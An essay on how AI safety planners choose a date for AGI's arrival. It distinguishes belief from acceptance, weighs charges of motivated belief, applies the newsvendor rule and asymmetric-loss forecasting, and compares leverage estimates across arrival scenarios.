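# Planning for early AGI and believing in early AGI

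## When AGI will arrive and which date to prepare for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody knows when it will arrive, and well-informed people's estimates range from a year or two to many decades. People who work on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm, still have to make plans. Many of them prepare for AGI within a few years. Some expect it that soon, while others consider that unlikely but think preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early.

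A researcher who thinks there is a 20% probability of AGI by the end of 2028 may still organize all her work around that date. She might turn down a research program that needs six years to produce results, hire people who can do the job now instead of training students, and spend her time on emergency procedures for a company that has just built AGI. If a colleague says she "has short timelines", the remark is accurate as a description of her planning but misleading as a description of what she expects, because she thinks AGI probably won't arrive by then.

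### Timelines and planning dates

In this field, a timeline is someone's view of when AGI will arrive. Properly, it is a probability distribution over the years in which AGI might arrive, with some probability left for "never". A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, such as the researcher's 20% for "AGI by the end of 2028". A percentile is the date by which arrival has a given probability, so 2028 is her 20th percentile. Her median is the date by which she thinks arrival is 50% likely, say 2036. The mode is the single most likely year. Because arrival dates can't be earlier than the present but have no upper limit, the distribution tends to rise quickly to an early peak and then decline over decades, which puts the mode well before the median.

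In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the example of a forecast published by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario and a leading voice for early dates. The forecast is for AI at least as good as the best human experts at practically every cognitive task. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. He could truthfully answer "2028", "2030" or "some time in the next 25 years, probably", and each answer would give a listener a different idea of what he thinks. Ord observes that almost everyone would take a bare "four years" to mean three to five. Specialists make similar mistakes. A reader commenting on the copy of *Broad Timelines* at LessWrong, a discussion forum popular in the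 field, had often heard good reasoners talk "as though the median is the estimate".

The term "short timelines" is also confusing because its meaning has changed. Ord cites an essay by Helen Toner on this point. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines expected AGI in roughly 10 to 20 years, while people with long timelines saw no sign that it would arrive within 30. Now a timeline of 10 to 20 years is considered long.

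A planning date is the arrival date by which a plan aims to be ready. Choosing one takes more than a probability distribution, because the sensible percentile depends on how bad it would be to be ready too late compared with too early. The most likely period is often a poor choice. On Kokotajlo's curve, AGI has a 35% chance of arriving in the next US presidential term, more than in any other, and a 28% chance of arriving in the current one. Someone who prepared only for the next term would be unprepared if AGI arrived in the current one. A planning date rests on a planning assumption, which is a claim the planner takes as given for the purpose of the plan, whether or not she thinks it probable. For example, the researcher's planning assumption is "AGI arrives in 2028", although her credence in it is 20%.

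### Belief and acceptance

Philosophers distinguished believing a claim from planning on it long before anyone applied the distinction to AI. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Michael Bratman (1992) argued that people decide what to do using both their beliefs and propositions they accept in a particular context. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and to reject it, or leave it open, in another where it matters just as much. Bratman denied that this is pretending or merely supposing, because the person actually reasons and acts on what she accepts.

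His wider theory of planning explains why people need such an attitude. When he reprinted the essay, Bratman (1999) wrote that people have limited time and attention and must coordinate with one another and with their later selves. So they settle on partial plans early and fill in the details later, and the settled part limits the options they consider. Similarly, the researcher who has settled on 2028 does not reconsider the whole distribution every time she interviews a candidate. She rules out the six-year program because it conflicts with the plan. Her colleagues, whose medians may range from 2029 to 2050, can work to one schedule without first agreeing on a forecast.

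L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) defines believing a proposition as having a disposition to feel it true when one considers the matter. Accepting it means having or adopting "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it, so that one uses it as a premise for reasoning and decisions in a given setting, even if it does not feel true. William Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith* quotes and discusses both definitions. Belief comes in degrees and cannot be summoned at will, whereas acceptance is voluntary and, for Cohen, all or nothing. This helps explain why a plan assumes one arrival date for AGI while the planner's timeline has a long tail.

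Alston gives the example of the captain of a football defense who has to guess the opponents' next play. The captain is far from sure, but he thinks the fullback will most likely run up the middle, so he accepts that this will happen and lines up his players accordingly. The 2028 planner differs from him because she takes as given something she thinks will probably not happen. Alston would perhaps say that she has adopted a working hypothesis, since he reserves "acceptance" for a more positive attitude than assuming something for the sake of action. Bratman's notion of acceptance fits her better, because on his view a person can take something as given because of practical pressures.

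Laura Soter argues in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* that acceptance may depend on a person's purposes and stakes, but belief should not. Beliefs supply the default picture of the world that people use in all their reasoning, mostly without noticing, and a picture that changed with their interests would be a bad guide. It would be irrational, and psychologically very odd, to believe on Tuesdays that Mercury is the planet closest to the sun and to stop believing it on Thursdays. A lawyer, however, can accept her client's innocence in the courtroom while believing him guilty, and drop the acceptance at brunch with her friends. Soter (2025) makes a similar case for friendship in *Reframing Epistemic Partiality*. On the traditional view, loyalty to a friend is no reason to believe him innocent against the evidence, but accepting his innocence is another way to stand by him.

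Planners also have an arithmetical reason to keep the stakes out of their probability estimates. Suppose AGI would do 10 units of damage if it arrived when no one was prepared. At a probability of 20%, the expected damage is 2 units, which already accounts for how bad the outcome would be. If the researcher raises her credence to 40% because an early arrival would be so bad, the expected damage becomes 4 units, and she has counted the stakes twice. She will also use the 40% in decisions where those stakes are irrelevant, such as placing a bet, planning her pension, or advising a student on whether to begin a doctorate.

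Soter mentions "encroachment" theorists, some of whom hold that the amount of evidence one needs for a justified belief depends on what is morally at stake. Even if they are right, the dispute is about how high a probability must be to count as a belief. Such a view might justify the researcher in saying "I believe AGI is coming in 2028" on thinner evidence, but it would not by itself change her 20% estimate.

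Acceptance has its own standards, though. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't, because experts find that outcome credible too. In Cohen's terms, he has accepted the more likely proposition, but he has still behaved irresponsibly. The researcher who prepares for the 20% case has a better reason for her choice than the mayor has for his, because hers is based on the consequences of being wrong.

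### The charge of motivated belief

Critics say that people in the field believe in early dates because it pays. In 2019 a critic inside the AI safety community made this case at length, focusing on funding. Optimistic founders raise more money than cautious ones. To justify a large grant, the head of a project has to claim that it is worth the sum, and AI work looks more valuable if AGI is near. So money pushes estimates toward early dates even if nobody sets out to lie. The critic pointed to the Human Brain Project, a European effort with a budget of more than a billion euros, whose founder had predicted in 2009 that a simulated human brain was ten years away. Fear of rivals can have the same effect. When Japan launched its Fifth Generation computing project in 1982, American researchers warned that the United States was about to lose its lead. A decade later, some of them said privately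 that colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the threat to win government support.

Secrecy made the critic more suspicious. By the critic's account, one AI organization claimed that AGI was probably coming within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying they might help somebody build it sooner. Outsiders cannot check such a claim. The critic used harsh words for all this, including "scam", but thought most of the people involved were deceiving themselves rather than consciously lying. The artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025) has since made a broader version of the charge, attributing speculation about AI partly to "opportunistic temptations" to exploit the economic and political turmoil around it.

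A commenter on the 2019 essay argued that biases run in both directions. A list of pressures toward early dates shows little if whoever made it did not also look for pressures toward late ones, and the commenter thought someone could write an equally persuasive essay about those. If one would find such examples whether or not the field leaned early, finding them should hardly change one's mind. He also noted that most of the people he knew who argued for early dates worked at nonprofits, and suggested asking AI researchers which opinions they would feel uncomfortable voicing. Another commenter described a pressure toward late dates. Researchers who had lived through the "AI winters", when funding dried up after broken promises, regarded late dates as scientifically respectable and early ones as hype.

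The critic conceded that pressures might exist on both sides but doubted that anyone could make an equally strong case for pressures to believe in late AGI. Somebody else pointed out that nonprofits and universities sell advice, and that a dangerous new technology is good for that business too. The reply seems right, since listing the pressures on one side can't show which side's are stronger. But it doesn't show that the pressures cancel out, and nobody in the exchange had measured them. A motive for holding a belief also wouldn't settle whether the belief was false. Six years later, a participant who had shared some of the critic's doubts wrote that the enthusiasts of 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right about the direction, because AI had far more room to grow than most people then thought.

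One commenter in that exchange offered a different explanation, that a planner who doesn't know when a disaster will come may reasonably give extra weight to the cases where it comes soon, and from outside her plans will look as if they came from a distorted forecast. Someone replied that it is still important to estimate the probabilities before weighing the outcomes, so that what is useful to assume doesn't affect what seems likely.

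Ord, in his essay for Forethought, thinks that much of the disagreement about timelines comes from people "describing different parts of the same elephant". Those who stress early dates, whether they are selling AI or worrying about it, often mean that the world could change completely within a few years, not that it will, and that this would matter enormously. More conservative speakers say that 10 to 20 years is likelier than just a few, without considering how much an early arrival would matter. These claims are compatible, and both are true on Ord's own distribution. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in the next five years, and his median is 2038. By transformative AI he means roughly AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

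This explanation does not fit everyone who names an early date, as examples in the same essay show. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI on the level of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". That is a confident statement of probability. A few years ago, Kokotajlo's median for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027, so he too once expected AI that early. Ord claims only that the confusion explains a substantial part of the disagreement, and he does not say how many speakers it applies to.

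### Four explanations of early dates

When a safety researcher says or seems to say that AGI is a few years off, at least four things could lie behind it.

Her listeners may have mistaken a planning assumption, or a story she set in 2028, for her estimate of when AGI will arrive.

The planner began by assuming that AGI would arrive in 2028, and after two years of meetings, budgets and drafts that all assume the same, her credence may have drifted upward until the date feels likely. Soter's psychological account of acceptance suggests how this could happen. On that account, a person who accepts a proposition stops her belief from having its usual effects on her reasoning and reasons from the accepted proposition instead, by much the same means that people use to regulate their emotions. If that is right, keeping belief and acceptance apart takes effort, which a planner could stop making. Whether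 planners do stop is an empirical question that Soter's theory leaves open.

She may hold a motivated belief, which is a credence shaped by what she gains from holding it. She might gain money, status, or the sense that her work is urgent. Motivated optimism here means optimism about when AGI will arrive, so a person can have it and still expect AGI to end in disaster.

Or she may simply have read the evidence soundly, and the evidence favors early dates.

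Three kinds of evidence can help distinguish these explanations: the probabilities people give when asked only for probabilities, whether their past forecasts were too early or too late, and how they revise their forecasts.

| Explanation | Answers to a bare question about probability | Past forecast errors | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The early date shrinks to a modest probability | No lean in the speaker's own probabilities | Both ways |
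| Drift | The early date survives, and more so the longer the person has planned around it | Too early | Toward the planning date, with or without news |
| Motivated belief | The early date survives, most of all among those who gain from it | Too early | Quickly toward earlier dates, slowly toward later ones |
| Sound reading | The early date survives, also among informed people with no plan and no stake | No lean across many forecasts | Both ways, in no direction one could predict |

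These tests don't easily separate drift from motivated belief, because both produce forecasts that are too early. The best way to separate them is to compare people. Drift should show up in a tenured academic who has planned around 2028 for years and gains nothing from it, and motivated belief in a fundraiser who has never planned around any date.

A forecaster who expects her estimate to move in a particular direction should move it now. Her credence today must therefore equal the average of the credences she might hold tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the researcher has a 20% credence in early AGI and expects a decisive experiment next month. It has a one-quarter chance of raising her credence to 50% and a three-quarters chance of lowering it to 10%. The average is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. She will usually move slightly toward later dates and occasionally move a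 lot toward earlier ones, so counting her revisions without considering their size would wrongly suggest a bias.

Medians also move as time passes. Suppose that 2028 ends without AGI and the researcher has learned nothing else. She removes the 20% she had placed on the years up to then. Half of the remaining 80% is 40%, so her new median is the year by which she had previously given AGI a 60% chance of arriving. That might move her median from 2036 to 2040, though she hasn't changed her mind about anything. A median that keeps moving later is therefore weak evidence of bias unless it moves faster than this. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's distribution has shifted later since 2023, while that of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI who expects AGI much later than Kokotajlo does, has shifted earlier. The two forecasts have moved toward each other, but two people are too few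 to establish a pattern.

AGI can arrive only once, so nobody has a record of predicting it. Any test of forecasters' errors has to use their forecasts of smaller steps in AI and assume that people who tend to predict those too early also tend to predict AGI too early.

All four explanations can be true at once, both of the field and of one person. Suppose a sound reading of the evidence would lead the researcher to an estimate of 12%. Two years of planning around 2028 have raised it to 17%, and her wish for her work to matter has added another three points. Then a journalist hears about her emergency procedures and reports that she predicts AGI in 2028. The charge of motivated belief would be correct about three points of her 20% estimate, but it wouldn't explain the gap between that estimate and the journalist's report.

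## How unequal costs pull the planning date ahead of the expected date

To get from a 20% credence to a planning date of 2028, the researcher also has to know how bad a mistake in either direction would be. If AGI arrives before she is ready, the company that built it has no emergency procedures. If it arrives long afterwards, she has spent years on standby and turned down slower work that would have been worthwhile. When being late is worse than being early, she should aim for a date before her median, and a short calculation shows how far before.

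### The newsvendor rule

Let T be the date on which AGI arrives, and let F(t) be the probability she gives to its arriving by date t. For her, F is 20% at the end of 2028 and 50% in 2036. She has to choose d, the date by which her preparations will be ready. Every year of being ready too late costs u, and every year of being ready too early costs e. Her expected cost is then

C(d) = u × E[max(d − T, 0)] + e × E[max(T − d, 0)]

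where E stands for the average over all possible arrival dates, weighted by their probabilities. The first term covers the years by which she is late, the second the years by which she is early.

Suppose she considers putting d off by one more month. With probability F(d), AGI will already have arrived, and the extra month makes her later still, which costs a month's worth of u. With probability 1 − F(d) it won't have arrived, and she saves a month's worth of e. Postponing makes sense as long as e × [1 − F(d)] is larger than u × F(d). Since F(d) can only grow as d moves into the future, the saving keeps shrinking and the cost keeps growing. She should stop where they are equal:

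u × F(d) = e × [1 − F(d)], which gives F(d) = e / (e + u).

If the two costs are equal, the fraction is one half and she should plan for her median, 2036. If being a year late costs four times as much as being a year early, the fraction is one fifth and she should plan for 2028, as she did. Choosing that date didn't require her to change her 20% probability of AGI by then.

Operations researchers know this result as the newsvendor rule. A newsvendor must buy his papers in the morning, before he knows how many customers will come. If he pays 80 cents for a paper and sells it for a dollar, a missed sale costs him 20 cents and an unsold paper costs him 80. He should therefore buy a number that has only a 20% chance of covering the day's demand, so he will sell out on most days. *The Newsvendor Problem*, an interactive guide to the model, traces it to Francis Edgeworth, who asked in 1888 how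 much cash a bank should hold against withdrawals, and to a 1951 paper by Arrow, Harris and Marschak. In the guide's formula, the cost of ordering one paper too few takes the place of e in the researcher's formula. Running out of papers corresponds to being ready too early, because in both cases the chosen number is lower than the actual one.

The answer is a percentile only because the costs grow in proportion to the error. Gneiting (2011) explains in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* that the best single number is the median if such costs are the same in both directions, and some other percentile if they differ. If the cost instead grows with the square of the error, the best number is the mean.

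### Two forecasters with nearly the same planning date

Ord's essay for Forethought contains two distributions to test the rule on. Kokotajlo's reaches 10% in 2027, 27% in 2028 and 50% in 2030, and passes 90% only after 2050. Ord's has its median in 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years after the essay's publication in March 2026, which puts his 10th percentile at about 2029 and his 90th at about 2126. Some of the difference may be due to Ord's higher bar for what counts as arrival.

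If being late is nine times as bad as being early, e / (e + u) is one tenth. Kokotajlo should then plan for 2027 and Ord for 2029, a gap of only two years, although their medians are eight years apart.

| Cost of a year too late, relative to a year too early | Percentile to plan for | Kokotajlo's planning date | Ord's planning date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50th | 2030 | 2038 |
| 4 times | 20th | 2028 | about 2031 |
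| 9 times | 10th | 2027 | about 2029 |
| One ninth | 90th | after 2050 | about 2126 |

Some of this agreement comes from measuring the gap in calendar years. Ord's median is about 12 years from the date of his essay and Kokotajlo's about 4; their 10th percentiles are 3 years and 1 year away. Both of Ord's dates are three times as distant as Kokotajlo's. When two people's timelines differ by a constant ratio like this, their dates are always closer together in years at lower percentiles, but the person with the longer timeline still has three times as long to prepare. The researcher could train a student in three years, but in one year she might only manage to hire somebody.

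Kokotajlo's forecast has moved earlier since Ord described it. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasters' medians for AI at that level earlier by about a year and a half, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier still. His planning date can't have moved as much, because at nine to one it was only about a year away. Ord gave 2038 again in July, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026).

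### Working back from the date to the belief

If someone is planning for AGI in 2027, the rule implies that she gives AGI by then a probability of F(2027) = e / (e + u). An observer can't calculate this without knowing the ratio of u to e. If she considers both kinds of error equally bad, the probability is 50%. If she considers u nine times as large as e, it is 10%, and if ninety-nine times as large, 1%. People could therefore plan for the same date while disagreeing widely about how likely AGI is by then.

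To work out the researcher's credence, the observer needs to know her cost ratio, which may differ from one decision to another. She might think that lacking emergency procedures when AGI arrives would be nineteen times as bad as having them early, and so write them in time for the 5th percentile of her distribution. She hires for her 20th percentile, and uses her median for her pension, where an error in either direction hurts about equally. If the observer knew all three ratios, the three dates would give him three points on her distribution. He would probably think she expects AGI almost immediately if he saw only the emergency procedures.

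Planning dates move later as time passes without AGI, just as medians do, and this could make the people who hold them look foolish. If 2029 comes without AGI and Ord has learned nothing else, his new 10th percentile will be his old 19th (the 10% now ruled out plus a tenth of the other 90%), which falls just before 2031. His planning date will have moved almost two years later over those three years. Someone who mistook it for a prediction would see AGI remain a few years away, and might suspect Ord of clinging to a failed forecast, even though he had said from the start that AGI was unlikely to arrive by 2029.

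### When a biased forecast is the right one

Economists study the same problem as asymmetric loss. A loss function gives the cost of a forecast error, and it is asymmetric if an error of a given size costs more in one direction than in the other. In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, first published in 1969, Granger (2001) objected that the classical theory of prediction assumed costs proportional to the square of the error. He thought costs in business and economics probably don't follow that rule and often aren't even symmetric. He suggested deliberately shifting the forecast away from the more costly error by adding a constant, and proved that under fairly general conditions the constant can be zero when costs are symmetric.

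Economists usually assume a loss function and test whether forecasts are rational. In *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002) instead looked for the loss function under which the forecasts would be rational. They later published the method in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005). When costs are proportional to the error, one number between 0 and 1 describes the asymmetry. In the researcher's case, it is e / (e + u). This number equals the probability a forecaster gave to an outcome below her forecast, so an analyst who knows her whole distribution can calculate it. Otherwise he needs a long record to see how often outcomes fell below her forecasts.

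Standard tests of rationality assume that errors in either direction are equally costly. In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) show that such tests can't distinguish an irrational forecaster from a rational one with unequal costs. Among professional forecasters of US growth, the rate at which rationality was rejected fell from nearly 30% to about 5% once they allowed for unequal costs, though they caution that their own tests have little power on short records. A forecaster who misuses information can also pass the standard test if her mistakes happen to offset the bias that her costs would justify.

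This defense of early planning dates can be tested if the cost ratio is held fixed. Otherwise, a critic could complain that it is too easy, because some ratio would excuse almost any lean toward early dates. If being late is four times as costly to a planner as being early, events should beat her planning dates about one time in five, whatever she knew when she set them. If, over many smaller AI milestones, this happens one time in five in ordinary years but almost never in years when she is applying for grants, the ratio doesn't explain her record unless being late really was more costly in the grant years.

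It also matters who bears the costs. Elliott and his co-authors mention business analysts whose fees depend on what clients think of their ability, so their forecasts need not reflect what they privately know. Someone who loses funding by naming late dates also has unequal costs, and she may do best to announce an early one. That would be rational, but it would mislead everyone who takes the date for her honest estimate. The theory of asymmetric loss shows that a lean toward early dates needn't come from a distorted belief, but not whether the lean serves the public or the forecaster.

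The question "When will AGI arrive?" is vague because it doesn't tell forecasters how their errors will count or which feature of their distribution, such as the median, to report. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, recommends specifying one or the other. He quotes three economists who point out that forecasters asked for their "best prediction" may report a mean, a median, a mode or some other percentile, because nobody has told them what "best" means. He also simulates forecasts of a volatile asset. A statistician who knows how the asset's value is generated forecasts its true mean each day, while an optimist always forecasts 5 and a pessimist always 0.05. After 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist narrowly has the smallest average absolute error, but the optimist has the smallest average error if each error is divided by the forecast.

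### How well the assumptions hold

The derivation assumed that the researcher knows the two costs. She doesn't, but she can put their averages into the formula as long as her uncertainty about them is independent of when AGI arrives. Suppose she thinks a year of lateness is equally likely to cost the same as a year of earliness or 17 times as much. The average is nine times as much, so the possibility of the higher cost brings her planning date forward to her 10th percentile.

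The planner has to guess these costs, and the rule is sensitive to them. On Ord's distribution, someone who wants a planning date of 2029 rather than 2038 only has to claim that being late is nine times as costly as being early, instead of equally costly, and there is no market price to check that claim against. So wishful thinking can bias the cost ratio even if she has kept it out of her credence. Regret is one way this could happen. Ord told Wiblin that people picture how they would feel if AGI made years of their work obsolete, and choose the plan they would regret least instead of the one that does the most good on average. Someone who adds that feeling to the cost of being late will plan for too early a date. The costs may also depend on when AGI arrives, for instance if effort does more good when AGI comes soon.

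The assumption that costs grow steadily with the years is less safe. If the researcher's staff lose heart and her donors lose patience, the fifth year of waiting costs more than the first. In the case Gneiting describes, costs grow with the square of the error and are the same for early and late errors. The best date is then the mean, and a long tail makes the mean very late. Ord gives a 10% chance that AGI is more than a century away, which by itself adds at least ten years to his average wait. His mean can't be earlier than about 2042. But each further year of waiting may instead add less cost than the one before. Once the researcher has written the emergency procedures, keeping them on file takes little effort, so the distant tail should hardly influence her date.

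The loss from being late might instead be the same whether a planner misses AGI by a week or by ten years, because the catastrophe has happened either way. Suppose she can buy readiness one year at a time. She should pay for a year whenever the chance that AGI arrives in it, multiplied by the loss, exceeds that year's cost. If the loss equals ten years of payments, the chance has to exceed 10%. Kokotajlo's figures give about 19% for 2028, since he puts 17 of the remaining 90 percentage points on that year. Ord's percentiles imply only about 3% to 7% a year until 2038 and less after that, so a planner with his distribution wouldn't buy readiness at all. The near agreement between the two forecasters therefore disappears at this loss, but it returns if the loss is large enough. If the loss equals fifty years of payments, the chance only has to exceed 2%, and both of them should be ready now.

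Preparations can also become outdated. Ord thinks that by 2035 different companies may lead the field with different technology, under governments nobody can foresee, and he is wary of work that depends on the details of today's world. He also worries that people who warned of AGI will lose credibility if many years pass without it. Both problems add to e, the cost of being early. If they double e while u stays at nine times the old value of e, the planning percentile rises from 10% to 18%, and Ord's planning date moves from 2029 to almost 2031.

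In the extreme case, preparations become useless after a few years. If they last three years and the planner can't renew them, Kokotajlo's distribution gives roughly a 28% chance that AGI arrives while they still work if she finishes at once, and about 40% if she finishes at the end of 2027. She should then wait until the end of 2027, even if being late is ninety-nine times as bad as being early. The rule therefore gives the earliest dates to the most durable work. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Forethought essay thinks expiry is usually a small problem, because work aimed at early AGI transfers well to worlds where AGI comes late. He thinks work aimed at late AGI transfers less well to worlds where it comes early. His view is probably right for a method for detecting deception in AI systems, but much less so for a good relationship with one company's current management.

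The weakest assumption is that she has to pick one date for everything. Ord's mayor, who lives beside the volcano, needs an evacuation plan in case it erupts within a year. He also needs earthworks to divert the lava, which take longer to build and would be useless in an early eruption. Neither project is a reason to skip the other. The value of a slow project depends partly on how likely it is to finish in time. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect. On his distribution, the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by 20%, so it is still the better choice if, when in time, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as something he could finish immediately. On Kokotajlo's distribution, the book loses more than half its expected value and would have to do more than twice as much good.

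By this reasoning, the researcher may have been wrong to turn down the six-year program. If she gives AGI a 35% chance of arriving within six years, the program keeps 65% of its value. It would be worth choosing if it would otherwise do more than about one and a half times as much good as her quick alternatives, and if somebody else could write the emergency procedures. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. He wants individuals to specialize in the work that suits them, while funders and governments check that somebody is preparing for every period in which AGI might plausibly arrive.

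On this view, planners can each choose the right date for their own work and still make a mistake as a group. If a hundred planners each correctly calculate that their work should be ready by 2028, nobody will be preparing for AGI that arrives in the 2030s. Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk are close to this mistake and may be betting on an early arrival instead of merely insuring against one, though he admits that he doesn't know everything they are working on. He thinks governments make the opposite mistake, and a larger one. Another commenter on the forum disagreed with him about the people who work on AI risk. Many of them work on problems other than keeping AI under control, and the commenter had seen practically none of them explain how those problems would get solved if AGI came soon.

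## Whether early arrival deserves more weight than its probability

The cost-ratio rule gives the researcher a date by which her preparations should be ready. She also has to divide her effort between possible arrival times, because work that would help if AGI arrived in 2028 often wouldn't help if it arrived in 2045. Planners in this field use "leverage" to mean how much good a unit of effort does if AGI arrives at a given time. The good she can expect from each unit of work aimed at one arrival time is its leverage multiplied by the probability that AGI arrives then.

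### An example of leverage weighting

Suppose she distinguishes early, middle and late arrival and gives them these credences and leverages, which are invented numbers.

| Arrival | Credence | Leverage | Credence × leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 5 | 1.0 |
| Middle | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Late | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |

Early arrival has the largest product in the last column, although she considers it the least likely. If every hour of work did as much good as the one before, she should spend all her time on it. But returns usually diminish, and the tenth person to draft emergency procedures for an AI company adds less than the first. Suppose that each doubling of the effort aimed at a scenario adds the same amount of good, in proportion to the scenario's leverage. The value of one more hour is then proportional to the scenario's product divided by the hours already going into it. She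 does best when an extra hour is worth the same in all three scenarios, so she should divide her hours in proportion to the products. Rounded, that is 49% of her effort for early arrival, 37% for middle and 15% for late.

Her credence in early arrival is still 20%. If she mistook the 49% for a probability and multiplied it by leverage again, she would count leverage twice.

The ranking depends heavily on the leverage of 5 assigned to early arrival. If that figure were below 3.75, middle arrival would rank first, so the argument needs good reasons to think that effort does several times as much good when AGI arrives early.

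### Reasons for higher early leverage

If AGI arrives in 2028, hardly anyone who isn't already working on safety will have time to start. If it arrives in 2045, researchers who are now children, along with governments and companies, will have had years to work on the problem, and one person's contribution today will be a small part of the total. An early arrival would probably also be more dangerous, so safety work would have more risk to reduce.

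In an older LessWrong thread, *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, someone who had come to expect AGI sooner wondered whether neglect was a reason to be "more inclined to act as if timelines are short". This is a question about what to accept, in Bratman's sense, because the answer needn't change anybody's probabilities. One reason in the thread for giving early arrival more weight was that safety researchers already worked at the companies that would probably build an early AGI, whereas a less sympathetic company or a government might build a late one. Another was that a war or another catastrophe before AGI could make preparations for a late arrival worthless. But one contributor expected to have little influence over an AGI that arrived within four years, and so gave more weight to arrivals between 4 and 25 years away. A student or newcomer to the field may well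 have the most leverage several years from now. Neglect might also return in a very late scenario if AI progress stalled for a long time and people came to regard safety researchers as doomsayers.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord compared work done now with the same work done decades later and concluded mostly against early research. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safe may later find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord called this nearsightedness. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later, while recruiting people or correcting the field's direction could be ten times as valuable if done early. In a survey of 174 experts from that period, the median date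 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Ord therefore recommended about a decade of recruiting and course setting, with more of the research on specific risks in later decades.

That plan fails if AI arrives before the later decades do. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that many people would be able to work on late risks but only those already around could work on early ones. He compared an extra unit of work on AI that comes "soon", within 20 years, with an extra unit on AI that comes "later", 20 to 70 years away:

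value of soon work / value of later work = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will be to it, and r is the total amount of work the problem will receive before anyone needs the solution. The ratio of r is inverted because work has diminishing returns. Since nobody knew how hard the problem was, Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving it grows with the logarithm of the work done, so an extra year of work does a tenth as much good in a world where the problem gets ten times as much work. He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose medians for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, early AI was less than a quarter as likely as later AI, but extra work on it was about three times as valuable.

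This calculation assumes that today's work has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. Raising the total done so far by 1% then leaves it 1% higher permanently, and with logarithmic returns this is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. Besides the probabilities, the comparison then depends only on how much work each problem has already received, because a smaller total is easier to raise by 1%. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the soon problem. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or about two thirds, so work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the soon problem.

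Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between these results and concluded only weakly in favor of more work on early AI. The individual estimates varied so widely that the first calculation yields 0.12 with the lowest figure anyone gave for each ratio and 153 with the highest. He also defined "soon" as the period up to 2035, a date that people in the field now treat as the middle of the range.

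### MacAskill and Taylor's estimates

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, January 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Mia Taylor challenge the common view that early arrival has the most leverage. They call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They set aside how likely each arrival date is and compare the good that effort does in three scenarios, in which AI systems become able to do all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

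In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably builds AGI first. The world is much like the present one, without binding international agreements or large US government spending on safety research. The AI safety community is rich because of its investments in AI companies, but has no time to spend most of that money well. In the 2035 scenario, other companies may have overtaken today's leaders, China may be ahead, and governments have had about a decade to get used to AI. By 2045, the United States and China are equally likely to lead. The safety community has had 20 more years to learn and save, but may lack good ways to spend its money if the field has become crowded or the important decisions are being made in China.

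MacAskill and Taylor think earlier arguments overlooked what would happen after humanity avoided an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control. Preventing a takeover is worth more if people would then make good use of the future, so the value of work against takeover is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without takeover. They estimated the value of that future by multiplying four probabilities, each of which assumes that things went well at the earlier steps.

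| Given no AI takeover | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
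| They reflect well and strike bargains with people of other values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

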